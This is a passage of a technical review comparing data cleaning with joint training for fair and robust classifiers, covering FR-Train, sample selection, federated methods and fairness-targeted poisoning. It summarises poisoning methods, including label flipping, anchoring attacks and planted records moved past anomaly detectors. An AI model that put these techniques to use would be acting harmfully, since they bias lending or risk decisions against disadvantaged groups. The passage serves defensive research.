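Post-processing is a staged method, while the two constraints act during training, but post-processing also enforced a stricter requirement. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences, so the last row is not clear evidence for joint training. The size of the effect may also not carry over to ordinary data, because Chang and colleagues removed the hardest examples from the clean training and test sets and made them available to the attacker. They removed these examples because the models otherwise barely beat a constant guess.

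Other attacks are designed to make a model unfair without hurting its accuracy much. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) flip the label of a real record and work out how small changes to its features would alter the retrained model. They then shift the features in the direction that leads to more refusals in the disadvantaged group and more approvals in the other. On COMPAS, disparities grew with the number of poisoned records, while accuracy suffered less. The attacker did not need to see the target model, since records designed against one logistic regression also worked on support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, though less well on decision trees and random forests. Without that access, however, results became erratic once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to reveal the attack.

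Solans and colleagues also tried a standard attack on accuracy and found that it affected fairness much less, but their models had no fairness constraint. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, an accuracy attack likewise raised the unconstrained model's gap only from 0.21 to 0.26, but it raised the gap of the model with the 0.01 limit from 0.06 to 0.30. An attack aimed only at accuracy can therefore make a model trained to be fair much less fair.

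Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, describe a cruder method that needs no gradients. In their *anchoring attack*, the attacker picks a real person in the data and adds records at or near the same point, with the same sex but the opposite label. The attacker targets men with unfavourable labels and women with favourable ones, which shifts the decision boundary in the men's favour. A second attack directly increases the covariance between sex and the distance from the decision boundary, and it did the most damage to fairness on the three datasets they used.

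Both of their attacks take cleaning into account. If an anomaly detector would reject a planted record, the attacker moves it to the nearest point that the detector accepts. Chang and colleagues' weaker attacker is even harder to stop by cleaning, because every record it adds is real and correctly labelled.

### Fairness scores as a target

If a defence relies on fairness measurements, an attacker can also manipulate those measurements. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about *federated learning*, in which several banks train a shared model without pooling their customers' records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends its parameters to a server, which averages them.

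An existing rule, FairFed, gives a bank less weight the further its fairness gap is from the average gap. Suppose two honest banks have equal-opportunity gaps of 0.2 and 0.4. A malicious bank can train its model to a gap of 0.3, which matches the average, and keep close to the maximum weight. A perfectly fair bank would be further from the average and get less weight. Trivedi and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which one malicious participant raised disparity under FairFed by 16.7% with data split at random and by 46.4% with data split by attribute.

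Their own rule uses each bank's gap directly. Bank $k$ with gap $F_k$ receives the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is a number slightly above 1. With three banks, gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, and $\eta=1.01$, the biased bank's weight is 0.16/1.74, or 9%, instead of a third. With $\eta=1.32$ it is 18%. More bias always means less weight, and no bank drops to zero, so every bank's customers still influence the model. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, a stealthy attacker's weight was 41 to 54% lower than under a comparison rule that ignored the banks' sizes.

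The guarantee has a major weakness, which Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that a bank willing to sabotage the model will still report its own fairness gap honestly. It also limits the attacker's weight, not the unfairness of the final model, and the rule does not contain the attack when the honest banks are already unfair. They say the most important experiment missing from their work is a comparison with FairTrade, a method that contained the earlier attack much better than FairFed did.

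### Cleaning that removes the wrong records

Deleting bad records can also remove correct ones. For instance, one method trains a model briefly and drops the records with the highest loss, but a correct label that is rare in its group can have a high loss too.

Suppose the lender's 1,000 files cover 900 men, of whom 720 are recorded as having repaid, and 100 women, of whom 20 are. An early model has learned little except that men usually repay and women usually don't, so it gives every man an 80% chance of repaying and every woman a 20% chance. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This loss is $-\ln 0.2=1.61$ for men recorded as defaulting and women recorded as having repaid, and $-\ln 0.8=0.22$ for everyone else.

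A filter that drops every loss above 1 removes the tampered men, but also the men who really defaulted and all 20 women who repaid. This changes the recorded repayment rate from 80% to 100% for men and from 20% to 0% for women. The next stage cannot calculate women's true-positive rate, and it can reach demographic parity only by approving women who, according to the cleaned data, all default. Real models learn from more than the applicant's sex, so the damage would usually be less complete.

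Even a successful filter can discard a lot of good data. *Step-E* (Du, 2025) trained an image classifier on 100 classes with labels from fallible human annotators, dropping a growing share of high-loss images as training went on. This gave 50.4% accuracy, compared with 43.3% without filtering and 43.9% when the same share was dropped once, early on. By the end of one run, the filter was excluding about 45% of the images, including about 77% of the mislabelled ones. Since about 40% of the labels were wrong, it must also have been excluding nearly a quarter of the correctly labelled images. Du warns that these may include minority or rare patterns but did not measure which images were dropped. *Step-E* cleans and trains in the same loop, so the risk also exists without a separate cleaning stage.

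Outlier detectors, which look for unusual records without using the labels, have a related problem because members of a minority are rare by definition. In simulations, *FairOD* (2020) found that the minority received higher outlier scores and more flags as the gap between the groups' sizes grew. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) tested a range of detectors on simulated data with different kinds of bias and found that all of them were prone to flagging the disadvantaged group disproportionately. The extent depended on how well each detector's criteria for an outlier suited the data.

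The one measurement on a tool built for cleaning is more reassuring. *Picket* (2020) tests a system that filters corrupted records out of tables. On two demographic datasets, the filter's results for majority and minority groups differed by less than 0.05 on a form of equal opportunity for most of the sensitive attributes. None of this work trains a model for fairness on the records that remain, so the size of the harm in a full pipeline is unknown. The detectors in *FairOD* are also meant to pick out people for human auditors to check, rather than to clean training data.

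Researchers have responded by building fairness into the detector. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) and *FairOD* both propose fairness-aware detectors, and the first is designed to avoid disparate impact, so that no group makes up an outsized share of the outliers. But the fairness-aware detectors tested in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* were still prone to disparate impact. That paper suggests that when groups really differ, a detector may have to treat them differently to avoid unequal results, and that even this would not protect small subgroups within a group.

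Requiring equal flagging rates can also work badly when corruption is concentrated in one group. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 90 of the 900 men's files and none of the 100 women's. A detector that finds exactly those 90 flags 10% of the men. To flag women at the same rate, it must discard ten valid files. If it picks the unusual ones, they could belong to half of the 20 women who repaid.

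### Limits that apply to every method

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked how well any learning method could do. In their model, each training record independently falls into the attacker's hands with probability $\alpha$. The attacker knows the method and all the data, and can replace those records with anything. Let $P_0$ be the minority's share of the population and $P_1$ the majority's. For any method, there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, the chosen model is worse than the best available one by at least

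$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\ \text{in error}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)}\ \text{in demographic parity difference}$$

as long as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is no more than $2P_0P_1$. With 1% of the data corrupted, the extra error is about 0.01 whatever the size of the groups. The extra parity gap is 0.056 if the minority is 10% of the population and 0.26 if it is 2%. For equal opportunity, the minority members with favourable labels take the place of the whole minority, and they are rarer still.

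The proof constructs two worlds that look the same after the attack. In both, nearly all men repay and nearly all women default, except for applicants from two small towns. In the first world, the applicants from Northtown are women who repay and those from Southtown are men who default. In the second, the towns are swapped. The lender has only two rules to choose from. One approves applicants from Northtown and refuses those from Southtown, and the other does the opposite. In either world, the attacker adds records from the other one until both worlds produce the same data. The lender then can't tell which world it is in, however many records it collects, so in one of them it will pick the rule that is worse on both accuracy and parity.

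In a variant of the construction, the lender ends up with a model that is as accurate as possible but has an unnecessary parity gap of at least $\alpha/(2P_0)$, capped at 1, which would not be detected by monitoring accuracy alone.

These worst cases depend on which rules the method may choose from. A lender allowed to approve everybody could always achieve perfect parity. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, also allow randomized rules. Their classifier follows an ordinary rule most of the time, but with probability $p$ it instead approves with probability $q$, where $p$ and $q$ are set separately for each group. They require the classifier to look perfectly fair on the corrupted data and ask how much real accuracy it loses as a result.

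With randomisation, the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is proportional to $\alpha$, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement. If women are 10% of the population and the attacker controls 1% of the data, the attacker can shift women's apparent approval rate by at most about nine points. Randomly changing about 9% of the decisions on women is enough to cancel this shift, and it affects less than 1% of all applicants. The shift is proportionally smaller for a larger group, so the total loss stays about the same. Randomisation allows these small corrections, which were impossible with a single threshold in the example of the ten applicants.

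It helps less with the other measures. For equal opportunity, the loss grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so, ignoring constants, corrupting 1% of the data could lower accuracy by ten points instead of one. The difficulty arises when a small group's true-positive rate is already high. A few planted records can push that rate from 95% to 100%, and the lender would have to find those records to bring it down again. It may be easier to raise everyone else's rate to 100%, which means approving more people who will default.

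Under equalized odds, the loss need not shrink as $\alpha$ does. A trick that Blum and colleagues use for a related measure shows why. If women are 1% of the files, an attacker who can add about as many records can copy each woman's file with the opposite label. Any rule then approves women recorded as repaying and women recorded as defaulting at the same rate. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender must approve both groups of men at that rate too, so its decisions about men can no longer depend on whether they would repay. Chang and colleagues' constrained models, which did so badly under attack, had to satisfy equalized odds.

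Blum and colleagues' result reduces the loss of accuracy but not the loss of fairness. Their classifier is fair as measured on the corrupted data, so in the example above its real approval rates could still differ between groups by several percentage points.

Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds apply to any method that learns from a single corrupted dataset, whether it cleans the data first, trains for both goals at once or adjusts the finished model. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that a joint method, minimising error plus $\lambda$ times the parity gap on the corrupted data, gets within a constant factor of these bounds, given enough records. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum, and it doesn't show that a staged method would do worse.

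These limits no longer apply in the same way if the developer has even a small set of records known to be clean, because the developer could use them to tell the two worlds apart. *FR-Train* relies on such a set, but a staged pipeline could also use one to guide the cleaning or check the finished model. An experiment that gives trusted records only to the joint method therefore tests the value of both the records and joint training.

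## Does training for both goals at once beat cleaning the data first?

Training for both goals at once usually beats cleaning the data first in experiments that compare them, but the clean-first pipelines in those experiments were often weak. In the best-known comparison, Roh and colleagues conclude that their joint method, FR-Train, handles flipped labels better than cleaning the data and then training for fairness. It clearly did on two of their three datasets, but on the third, a fairness method with no cleaning did about as well as FR-Train. Their results also suggest that much of FR-Train's advantage comes from the information its parts exchange, not only from training for both goals at once.

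### How FR-Train works

FR-Train trains a classifier against two discriminators, one for fairness and one for robustness to poisoning.

The fairness discriminator guesses an applicant's sex from the prediction. Roh and colleagues prove that its best possible score gives the *mutual information* between sex and prediction, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(Z;\hat Y)=\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log D_Z(\hat Y)\right]+H(Z)$$

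Here $Z$ is the applicant's sex, $\hat Y$ is the prediction, and $D_Z(\hat Y)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct sex. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, the uncertainty about sex before seeing the prediction. When the lender approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, men make up 59% of the approved applicants and 41% of the refused ones, and the best discriminator outputs these probabilities. The mutual information is 0.016. It would be 0 with equal approval rates and 0.69 if the lender approved every man and no woman.

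The robustness discriminator distinguishes training records, which carry the classifier's predictions, from records in the clean set. Suppose flipped labels have trained the classifier to reject men with good credit. Most such men in the clean set repaid, so a record showing a man with good credit who was rejected almost certainly comes from the training data. The classifier can remove this difference only by approving these men.

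The classifier minimises a weighted sum:

$$\min\; L_1+\lambda_1L_2+\lambda_2L_3$$

$L_1$ is the ordinary loss on the training labels, $L_2$ the fairness discriminator's score and $L_3$ the robustness discriminator's score. Each discriminator maximises its own term. $L_2$ and $L_3$ can conflict even on clean data, because $L_2$ is lowest when approvals don't depend on sex and $L_3$ is lowest when predictions look like the clean labels. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the clean set repaid, no classifier can bring both terms to zero, so the weights on the terms determine the compromise.

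Roh and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to a small value such as 0.1 on clean data and to between 0.2 and 0.4 on poisoned data. They therefore relied on knowing whether the data had been poisoned, which a lender would not know.

The robustness discriminator also supplies a weight for each training record, which applies in both $L_1$ and $L_2$:

$$W=R+D^r(1-R),\qquad R=\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_c}{L_d}-C\right)$$

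$D^r$ is the estimated probability that the record comes from the clean set. $L_c$ and $L_d$ are the losses of the classifier and the discriminator, $C$ is a constant between 0 and 3, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. With $R=0.5$, a record with $D^r=0.2$ gets a weight of 0.6 and one with $D^r=0.9$ gets 0.95. The weights are meant to depend on the discriminator only once it performs at least as well as the classifier. As printed, the formula does the reverse, because a low discriminator loss raises $R$ and pushes every weight towards 1. $R$ and $1-R$ may be swapped in the printed formula.

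Even this joint method begins by training the classifier alone for the first few passes through the data, and it keeps the fairness discriminator frozen until the classifier reaches a certain accuracy.

### The comparison with staged pipelines

Roh and colleagues used 2,000 synthetic records, 7,214 COMPAS records and 45,222 records from AdultCensus, a US census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex was the protected attribute. They flipped 10% of the training labels, all in one group, choosing the flips that would reduce accuracy most. They tested every model on clean data.

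Their staged pipelines begin with a method they call RML, which learns a weight for each training record by *meta-learning*. A record gets more weight if training on it would lower the loss on the clean set. The second stage applies one of three fairness methods to the weighted records:

- Fairness Constraints (FC) adds a penalty for differences in predictions between the groups.
- Label Bias Correction (LBC) assumes that the recorded labels are biased versions of fair ones, and repeatedly reweights the records and retrains.
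- Adversarial Debiasing (AD) uses a fairness discriminator, and FR-Train is an extension of it.

RML and FR-Train used the same clean sets, so the joint method had no advantage from extra trusted records. These sets were 10% as large as the training data for the synthetic records and 5% for the real ones.

For the real datasets, crowd workers supplied the "clean" labels by guessing from a person's details whether they had reoffended (COMPAS) or had a high income (AdultCensus). Averaged over 11 workers, the guesses were about as accurate as a logistic regression trained on the true labels, which is 66% accurate on COMPAS and 80% on AdultCensus. Roughly a third of the "clean" COMPAS labels were therefore wrong. These errors made surprisingly little difference, since true labels would have raised FR-Train's accuracy on COMPAS only from 0.670 to 0.674, and its disparate impact ratio from 0.846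 to 0.899.

The table gives the disparate impact ratio and then the accuracy after training on poisoned data. Roh and colleagues adjusted the fairness methods to have similar ratios where possible, at around 0.8.

| Method | Synthetic | COMPAS | AdultCensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .446 / .819 | .454 / .631 | .189 / .819 |
| RML only | .395 / .869 | .575 / .646 | .268 / .840 |
| FC only | .831 / .760 | .794 / .612 | .741 / .801 |
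| LBC only | .827 / .715 | .838 / .671 | .760 / .792 |
| AD only | .834 / .769 | .813 / .570 | .755 / .563 |
| RML, then FC | .802 / .529 | .560 / .645 | .821 / .780 |
| RML, then LBC | .810 / .752 | .869 / .646 | .762 / .788 |
| RML, then AD | .808 / .756 | .820 / .573 | .834 / .647 |
| FR-Train | .827 / .814 | .846 / .670 | .847 / .809 |

On the synthetic data and AdultCensus, FR-Train is fairer and more accurate than all three staged pipelines. On COMPAS, RML followed by LBC is fairer than FR-Train but less accurate. LBC alone comes within one point of FR-Train on both measures without using any clean records. Flipping the labels had not reduced LBC's accuracy, and cleaning the data first lowered it by 2.5 points.

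### Signs that the staged pipelines were weak

The oddest result in the table is the accuracy of 0.529 for RML followed by FC on the synthetic data. RML alone reached 0.869, close to its 0.876 on clean data, so it coped well with the flipped labels. FC alone reached 0.806 on clean data, and the pipeline should have come close to that if RML's weights had simply removed the poison. Instead, it was 23 points less accurate than FC with no cleaning. This is probably because RML chooses weights to suit the model it is training at that moment, and they may not suit another model.

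Some of the AdultCensus baselines were little or no better than a model that predicts a low income for everybody. Such a model is about 75% accurate, because about 75% of the people in the test set have low incomes, and its demographic parity difference is zero. RML followed by AD was only 65% accurate. RML followed by FC was 78% accurate, but it predicted a high income for only 6% of people, when about 25% have one.

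Another warning is that some models Roh and colleagues trained on the small clean set alone did better than pipelines in the main comparison, although they describe the clean-set models as worse. On AdultCensus, LBC trained on the clean set had a ratio of 0.795 and an accuracy of 0.799, beating RML followed by LBC on both measures. On COMPAS, FC trained on the clean set had a ratio of 0.796 and an accuracy of 0.647, against 0.560 and 0.645 for RML followed by FC. The RML pipelines had about 20 times as much additional data and still did worse, which suggests that they used it badly. Roh and colleagues tuned FR-Train but not RML, on the grounds that RML has no setting that adjusts fairness.

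Luck may also have played a part. The table shows single runs, and when Roh and colleagues repeated FR-Train with ten random seeds, its average accuracy was lower on every dataset:

| Dataset | Ratio, table | Ratio, ten-seed mean | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, ten-seed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | .827 | .795 | .814 | .805 |
| COMPAS | .846 | .827 | .670 | .653 |
| AdultCensus | .847 | .871 | .809 | .796 |

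On AdultCensus the average still beats every staged pipeline on both measures. On the synthetic data its ratio is slightly lower than theirs, but its accuracy is about five points higher. On COMPAS it is worse on both measures than the single run of LBC alone. The other methods have no repeated runs, so the effect of chance on their figures is unknown.

The comparison also depends on the fairness measure. By equal opportunity, FR-Train was the least fair of the three methods on AdultCensus. The published counts show that it correctly identified 71% of the women with high incomes but only 37% of the men, a gap of 34 points, compared with 24 for RML followed by FC and 4 for RML followed by AD. The gap arose because FR-Train was trained for demographic parity on data where 32% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. Roh and colleagues also trained FR-Train for equalized odds, but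 they compared it only with logistic regression, whose accuracy in that test matches its figures for clean data. Comparing the two approaches on equalized odds would have been a harder test, because corrupted labels can make a model appear to violate equalized odds when it doesn't.

The main comparison also covers only one order, cleaning first, and one kind of attack. Roh and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels to 40% on the synthetic data but did not run the staged pipelines at that level. FR-Train still had an accuracy of 0.806 and a ratio of 0.765 there.

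### What the example weights add

Roh and colleagues also removed parts of FR-Train and retrained it on the poisoned COMPAS data. The last row repeats the best staged pipeline for comparison.

| Version | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness discriminator | .802 | .580 |
| No fairness discriminator | .420 | .632 |
| Both discriminators, no example weights | .840 | .624 |
| Full FR-Train | .846 | .670 |
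| RML, then LBC | .869 | .646 |

On COMPAS, joint training with both discriminators but no example weights is worse than the staged pipeline on both measures. The robustness discriminator adds 4.4 points of accuracy, and the example weights add another 4.6. Joint training was therefore more accurate than the staged pipeline only when it weighted records by how trustworthy they appeared.

Down-weighting suspect records is a form of cleaning, which FR-Train repeats as the model changes. A staged pipeline could train the same discriminator first, freeze the record weights, and then train for fairness. Roh and colleagues did not run that experiment, which would show whether continually updating the weights matters or only their quality does.

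FR-Train had an advantage over RML when clean records were very scarce. With a clean set of 0.1% of the synthetic training data, a couple of records, RML's accuracy fell to 0.714 and its ratio to 0.098. FR-Train also did worse, but lowering $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 avoided most of the harm. RML has no equivalent setting that reduces its reliance on the clean set.

### Selecting records for both goals

A year later, *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) provided a fairer test of staging. Its joint method, which needs no clean records or discriminators, combines a cleaning method with a fairness method. One of the staged baselines uses the same two methods in sequence.

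The cleaning method, ITLM, repeatedly selects the records with the lowest loss and trains on them. It risks the same error as in the lender example, where a filter dropped all 20 women who had repaid. In COMPAS, the smallest of the four combinations of sex and outcome had the highest loss throughout training, so ITLM would remove its records most often. After the team flipped 10% of the labels, ITLM raised accuracy on COMPAS from 0.503 to 0.536 but widened the equalized odds gap from 0.123 to 0.145. The gap also widened on AdultCensus, from 0.070 to 0.087, but narrowed on synthetic data, from 0.557 to 0.424. These gaps compare each group with the whole population, so they are smaller than gaps between the groups.

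The joint method limits how much of the selected data can come from each group:

$$\max_{p}\;\sum_i(\ell_{\max}-\ell_i)\,p_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\le\tau n,\qquad N_{y,z}\le\lambda_{y,z}N_y$$

For each record $i$ of the $n$ records, $p_i$ is 1 if the method keeps the record and 0 if not, and $\ell_i$ is the record's loss. The highest loss of any record is $\ell_{\max}$, and $\tau$ is the share of labels believed to be correct. $N_y$ is the number of kept records with label $y$, and $N_{y,z}$ is the number of those that also belong to group $z$.

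In the lender example, 720 men and 20 women are recorded as having repaid. Suppose men can make up at most 95% of the kept files with this label. If the filter drops all the women, it can't keep any men. If it keeps all 20 women, it can keep up to 380 men. Each woman's file is worth keeping despite its high loss, because it allows the filter to keep 19 men's files with low losses. However, at least 340 of the men's files go unused.

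Finding the best selection is strongly NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time. Roh and colleagues therefore use a greedy method that sorts the records from lowest to highest loss and adds each one unless it would break a limit. The method is fast enough to repeat in every pass through the data, but it may miss the best selection.

The model then trains on the selected records, with extra weight for any group that has fewer than its allotted share. After each pass, a method called FairBatch adjusts the shares. If the model's loss is higher for women who repaid than for men who repaid, FairBatch slightly raises the women's share. The current model affects which records count as clean, and its fairness affects how many records each group can contribute.

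Both staged baselines start with ITLM. One then runs FairBatch on the remaining records, and the other adds a penalty on the covariance between sex and the model's predictions. The team used cross-validation to choose the settings that gave each baseline the best fairness at an accuracy similar to the other methods', and ran every experiment with five random seeds. These are the best-tuned staged baselines in this line of work. The table gives the gaps in equalized odds (EO) and demographic parity (DP) (lower is better). In half of the tests, the attacker flips labels in one group only.

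| Data and flipped labels | EO, joint | EO, ITLM then FairBatch | EO, ITLM then penalty | DP, joint | DP, ITLM then FairBatch | DP, ITLM then penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, any group | .064 | .199 | .172 | .006 | .089 | .068 |
| Synthetic, one group | .040 | .108 | .080 | .039 | .067 | .044 |
| COMPAS, any group | .044 | .064 | .074 | .025 | .039 | .059 |
| COMPAS, one group | .084 | .315 | .436 | .024 | .130 | .094 |
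| AdultCensus, any group | .029 | .047 | .082 | .049 | .073 | .054 |
| AdultCensus, one group | .047 | .047 | .161 | .034 | .053 | .013 |

The joint method has a smaller fairness gap than both staged pipelines in ten of the twelve comparisons. It ties with one pipeline in another, and in the last the staged penalty method is clearly fairer, with a gap of 0.013 against 0.034. Roh and colleagues report that the staged pipelines were also usually less accurate. The COMPAS results are less impressive than they look, because the joint method's accuracy there was only 0.52 to 0.55, and a model that guesses at random has no gap.

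One simplified version of the joint method comes close to isolating the effect of timing. It drops the limits on each group's share of the selection, but still cleans by loss and applies FairBatch's weights in every pass. ITLM followed by FairBatch does the same two things in sequence. On synthetic data, the simplified joint version had much smaller gaps than the staged version, 0.070 against 0.199 for equalized odds and 0.036 against 0.089 for demographic parity. On COMPAS, the staged version had the smaller gaps, 0.064 against 0.110 for equalized odds and 0.039 against 0.073 for demographic parity. The joint method did better than the staged version on COMPAS only when the fairness limits also affected which records it kept. FR-Train without its example weights failed on COMPAS in a similar way.

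The same experiments show how much FR-Train depends on its trusted records. When trained for equalized odds on COMPAS, it reached an accuracy of 0.620 with a clean reference set and 0.502 with one as corrupted as the training data. Cleaning the corrupted reference set with ITLM first raised accuracy only to 0.531. The selection method reached 0.521 without any reference set. However, it and the ITLM pipelines were given the true share of correct labels, which a developer would have to estimate. The experiments also covered only logistic regression and label errors.

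### Cleaning that takes fairness into account

If staging falls short because the cleaning ignores fairness, a developer could keep the stages and make the cleaning account for fairness. Roh and colleagues tried this by adding a fairness penalty to ITLM, the cleaning step, before the fair training. On the synthetic data, the change improved results in three of four tests when the fair training used FairBatch, and in one of them the demographic parity gap fell from 0.089 to 0.045. When the fair training used the covariance penalty, the change made results worse in all four tests. Neither version performed as well as the joint method.

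Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, put all of the fairness work into the first stage. Their method changes suspect labels instead of dropping records, then trains an ordinary model on the result. It ranks the labels by a score:

$$\text{score}_i=0.2\,(1-M_i)+0.6\,L_i+0.2\,\Delta DP_i$$

$M_i$ is high when an initial model is confident about record $i$. $L_i$ measures how strongly the label disagrees with those of the ten most similar records, with closer neighbours counting for more. $\Delta DP_i$ measures how much changing the label would narrow the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels. The method therefore gives priority to changing labels that are uncertain, unlike their neighbours' and harmful to parity.

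The number of changes depends only on the groups' rates. Suppose 58 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women are recorded as having repaid. The overall rate is 50%, and a tolerance of 5% allows each group a rate between 47.5% and 52.5%. The method changes six men's labels to "defaulted" and six women's to "repaid". It would make the same number of changes if all 200 labels were correct, so it can introduce errors when the groups actually repay at different rates.

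Sulaiman and Roy designed their experiment to avoid this difficulty. They used a million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with age as the protected attribute. Before adding errors, they shuffled the ages so that age had no connection to fraud. They then changed labels only in the older group, so any real difference between the groups' rates came from the errors they had added.

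They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random fraudulent application above a random legitimate one. With 5%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong, GFLC had an AUC of 0.874, 0.843 and 0.799, while an earlier method for fairness-aware label correction had 0.813, 0.783 and 0.752. But the earlier method's figures are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings, while GFLC used one fixed choice, so a tuned version of the earlier method might have done better. The comparison included no joint method, so it shows that a staged method can be improved, but not how such methods compare with joint training.

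### Several participants training one model

Federated learning has a similar problem with whole participants instead of single records. In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) call a model fair if it works well both for participants with rare data and for those with common data, so their results don't concern protected groups. They made some participants' data rare by adding visual noise to the images, and gave some of the others wrong labels. Both kinds of participant have a high loss, so a fair method gives too much weight to those with wrong labels, and a robust method gives too little to those with rare data.

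FedPCA distinguishes wrong labels from rare data with a second measure that doesn't use labels. This *dispersion score* measures how far apart the clusters of a participant's images lie in the network's internal features. If the score is high, the network can distinguish the images and should have a low loss. A high loss therefore suggests wrong labels when the dispersion score is high, and rare data when it is low. Wu and colleagues compare this to a student who doubts the teacher's answer only on the kinds of problems the student can usually solve.

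In each round, the server sorts the participants into three groups by loss and dispersion. One version of FedPCA discards the data of the suspect group, and another keeps only images that the model classifies with high confidence. The server then combines the participants' models with weights proportional to

$$N\,r\,e^{-qS}$$

where $N$ is the number of images used, $r$ the estimated reliability of their labels, $S$ the dispersion score and $q$ a constant. With $q=3$, a participant whose score is 0.5 lower than another's gets about 4.5 times the weight, which favours rare data.

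In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a fifth of the participants had only randomly flipped labels. The version that discards suspect data reached 79.8% accuracy on whichever kind of image it handled worse, compared with 64.0% for ordinary federated training. Most of the "fair and robust" competitors are not staged pipelines, because they merge the models from a fair method and a robust method. The best of these reached 76.5%. H-nobs, the competitor closest to a staged pipeline, removes the participants with the largest gradients and then combines the rest fairly. It reached 74.6%, even though Wu and colleagues gave it the number of participants with wrong labels.

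The advantage seems to come from better cleaning. When Wu and colleagues added FedPCA's method of discarding suspect data to FedISM, an existing fair method, accuracy on the worse kind of image rose from 69.1% to 81.7%, higher than FedPCA's. On brain scans, the combination reached 80.1% and FedPCA 80.2%. Developers could therefore replace FedPCA's fairness part without losing much, as long as they kept the cleaning. All these versions repeat the cleaning during training, and the comparison did not include a pipeline that identifies the bad participants once and then trains on the rest.

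Federated *multi-task learning* avoids some of the conflict by giving each participant a personalised model. Ditto, which Wu and colleagues describe as an early attempt to combine the two goals, takes this approach. An honest participant with unusual data can then have a model that fits its data, even if the shared model fits it poorly. Ditto defines fairness as similar performance across devices. Its reported gains over existing methods don't isolate the effect of joint training, because comparing personalised models with a single shared model changes more than whether the two goals are pursued together or in sequence.

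### Errors with a harmful pattern

A bad pattern of errors can do much more damage than the attacks in these experiments. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a tool that searches for the most damaging pattern. It first tries different combinations of attributes to choose which records to corrupt, then adjusts details such as the exact ranges and the share of records affected. After each change it reruns the whole pipeline and measures the result, so it works on any combination of cleaning and training. In one test with logistic regression, random corruption of 10% of the data left an AUC of 0.85, while the pattern SAVAGE found reduced it to 0.58.

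Zhu and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in AdultCensus in the way most harmful to equal opportunity. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the people with high incomes and is usually right about those it picks.

| Method | F1 | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .32 | .22 |
| Reweighing | .21 | .49 |
| Learning Fair Representations | .01 | .01 |
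| Fair Sampler | .20 | .06 |

Without the errors, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.555 and the fairness methods all had at least 0.471. With the errors, the gap stayed small for Fair Sampler, the only one of these methods designed for label errors, but its F1 fell by more than half. Reweighing, which adjusts the weights of the training records without allowing for errors, more than doubled the gap. Learning Fair Representations had almost no gap because it identified hardly anyone with a high income.

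This test didn't include a pipeline that cleaned the labels and then trained for fairness, so it can't show whether that approach would have done better or worse. Other tests give little reason to expect cleaning alone to solve the problem. When SAVAGE put label errors or selection bias into 15% of the AdultCensus records, every automated cleaning tool tested ended with an AUC below 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

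The labels that record which group each person belongs to can also be wrong, a case that the experiments with FR-Train and sample selection leave out. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) flipped up to half of the group labels in the AdultCensus training data, which made an existing fairness method much less fair. Correcting the income labels would not help, because the method would still be comparing the wrong groups.

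They prove that a model which meets their fairness limit for the recorded groups can exceed it for the true groups by at most $\gamma$, an upper bound on how far the recorded groups' data differ from the true groups' data. Their remedy is a joint objective that requires the model to be fair for every distribution within $\gamma$ of the recorded one. The guarantee depends on a good estimate of $\gamma$. If the estimate is too low, the true groups may fall outside the protected range, and if it is too high, the model has to meet needlessly strict requirements.

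## Do fairness and resistance to adversarial examples pull against each other?

Fairness and resistance to adversarial examples conflict when fairness means similar accuracy for every output label. Several experiments on images show this, and a proof for a simple model explains why. There is much less evidence about fairness between groups of people, such as men and women, and according to one analysis, the two goals can support each other in that case.

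### How evening out errors can weaken a model

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that fair training moves a model's decision boundary to a place where small changes to the input alter more predictions. A revised version appeared in 2024 as *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their fair models minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

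$$L(D)+\lambda\sum_{a}\left|L(D_a)-L(D)\right|$$

$D$ is the training data, $D_a$ is the part from group $a$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness. The penalty is zero when every group has the same average loss, which should make the groups' error rates similar.

In their theory, the groups are the output labels. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score and approves everyone above a threshold $\theta$. Half of the applicants would default, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other half would repay, and their scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. An attacker can shift any score by up to 0.5 in either direction. With these numbers, Tran and colleagues' formulas give the following thresholds:

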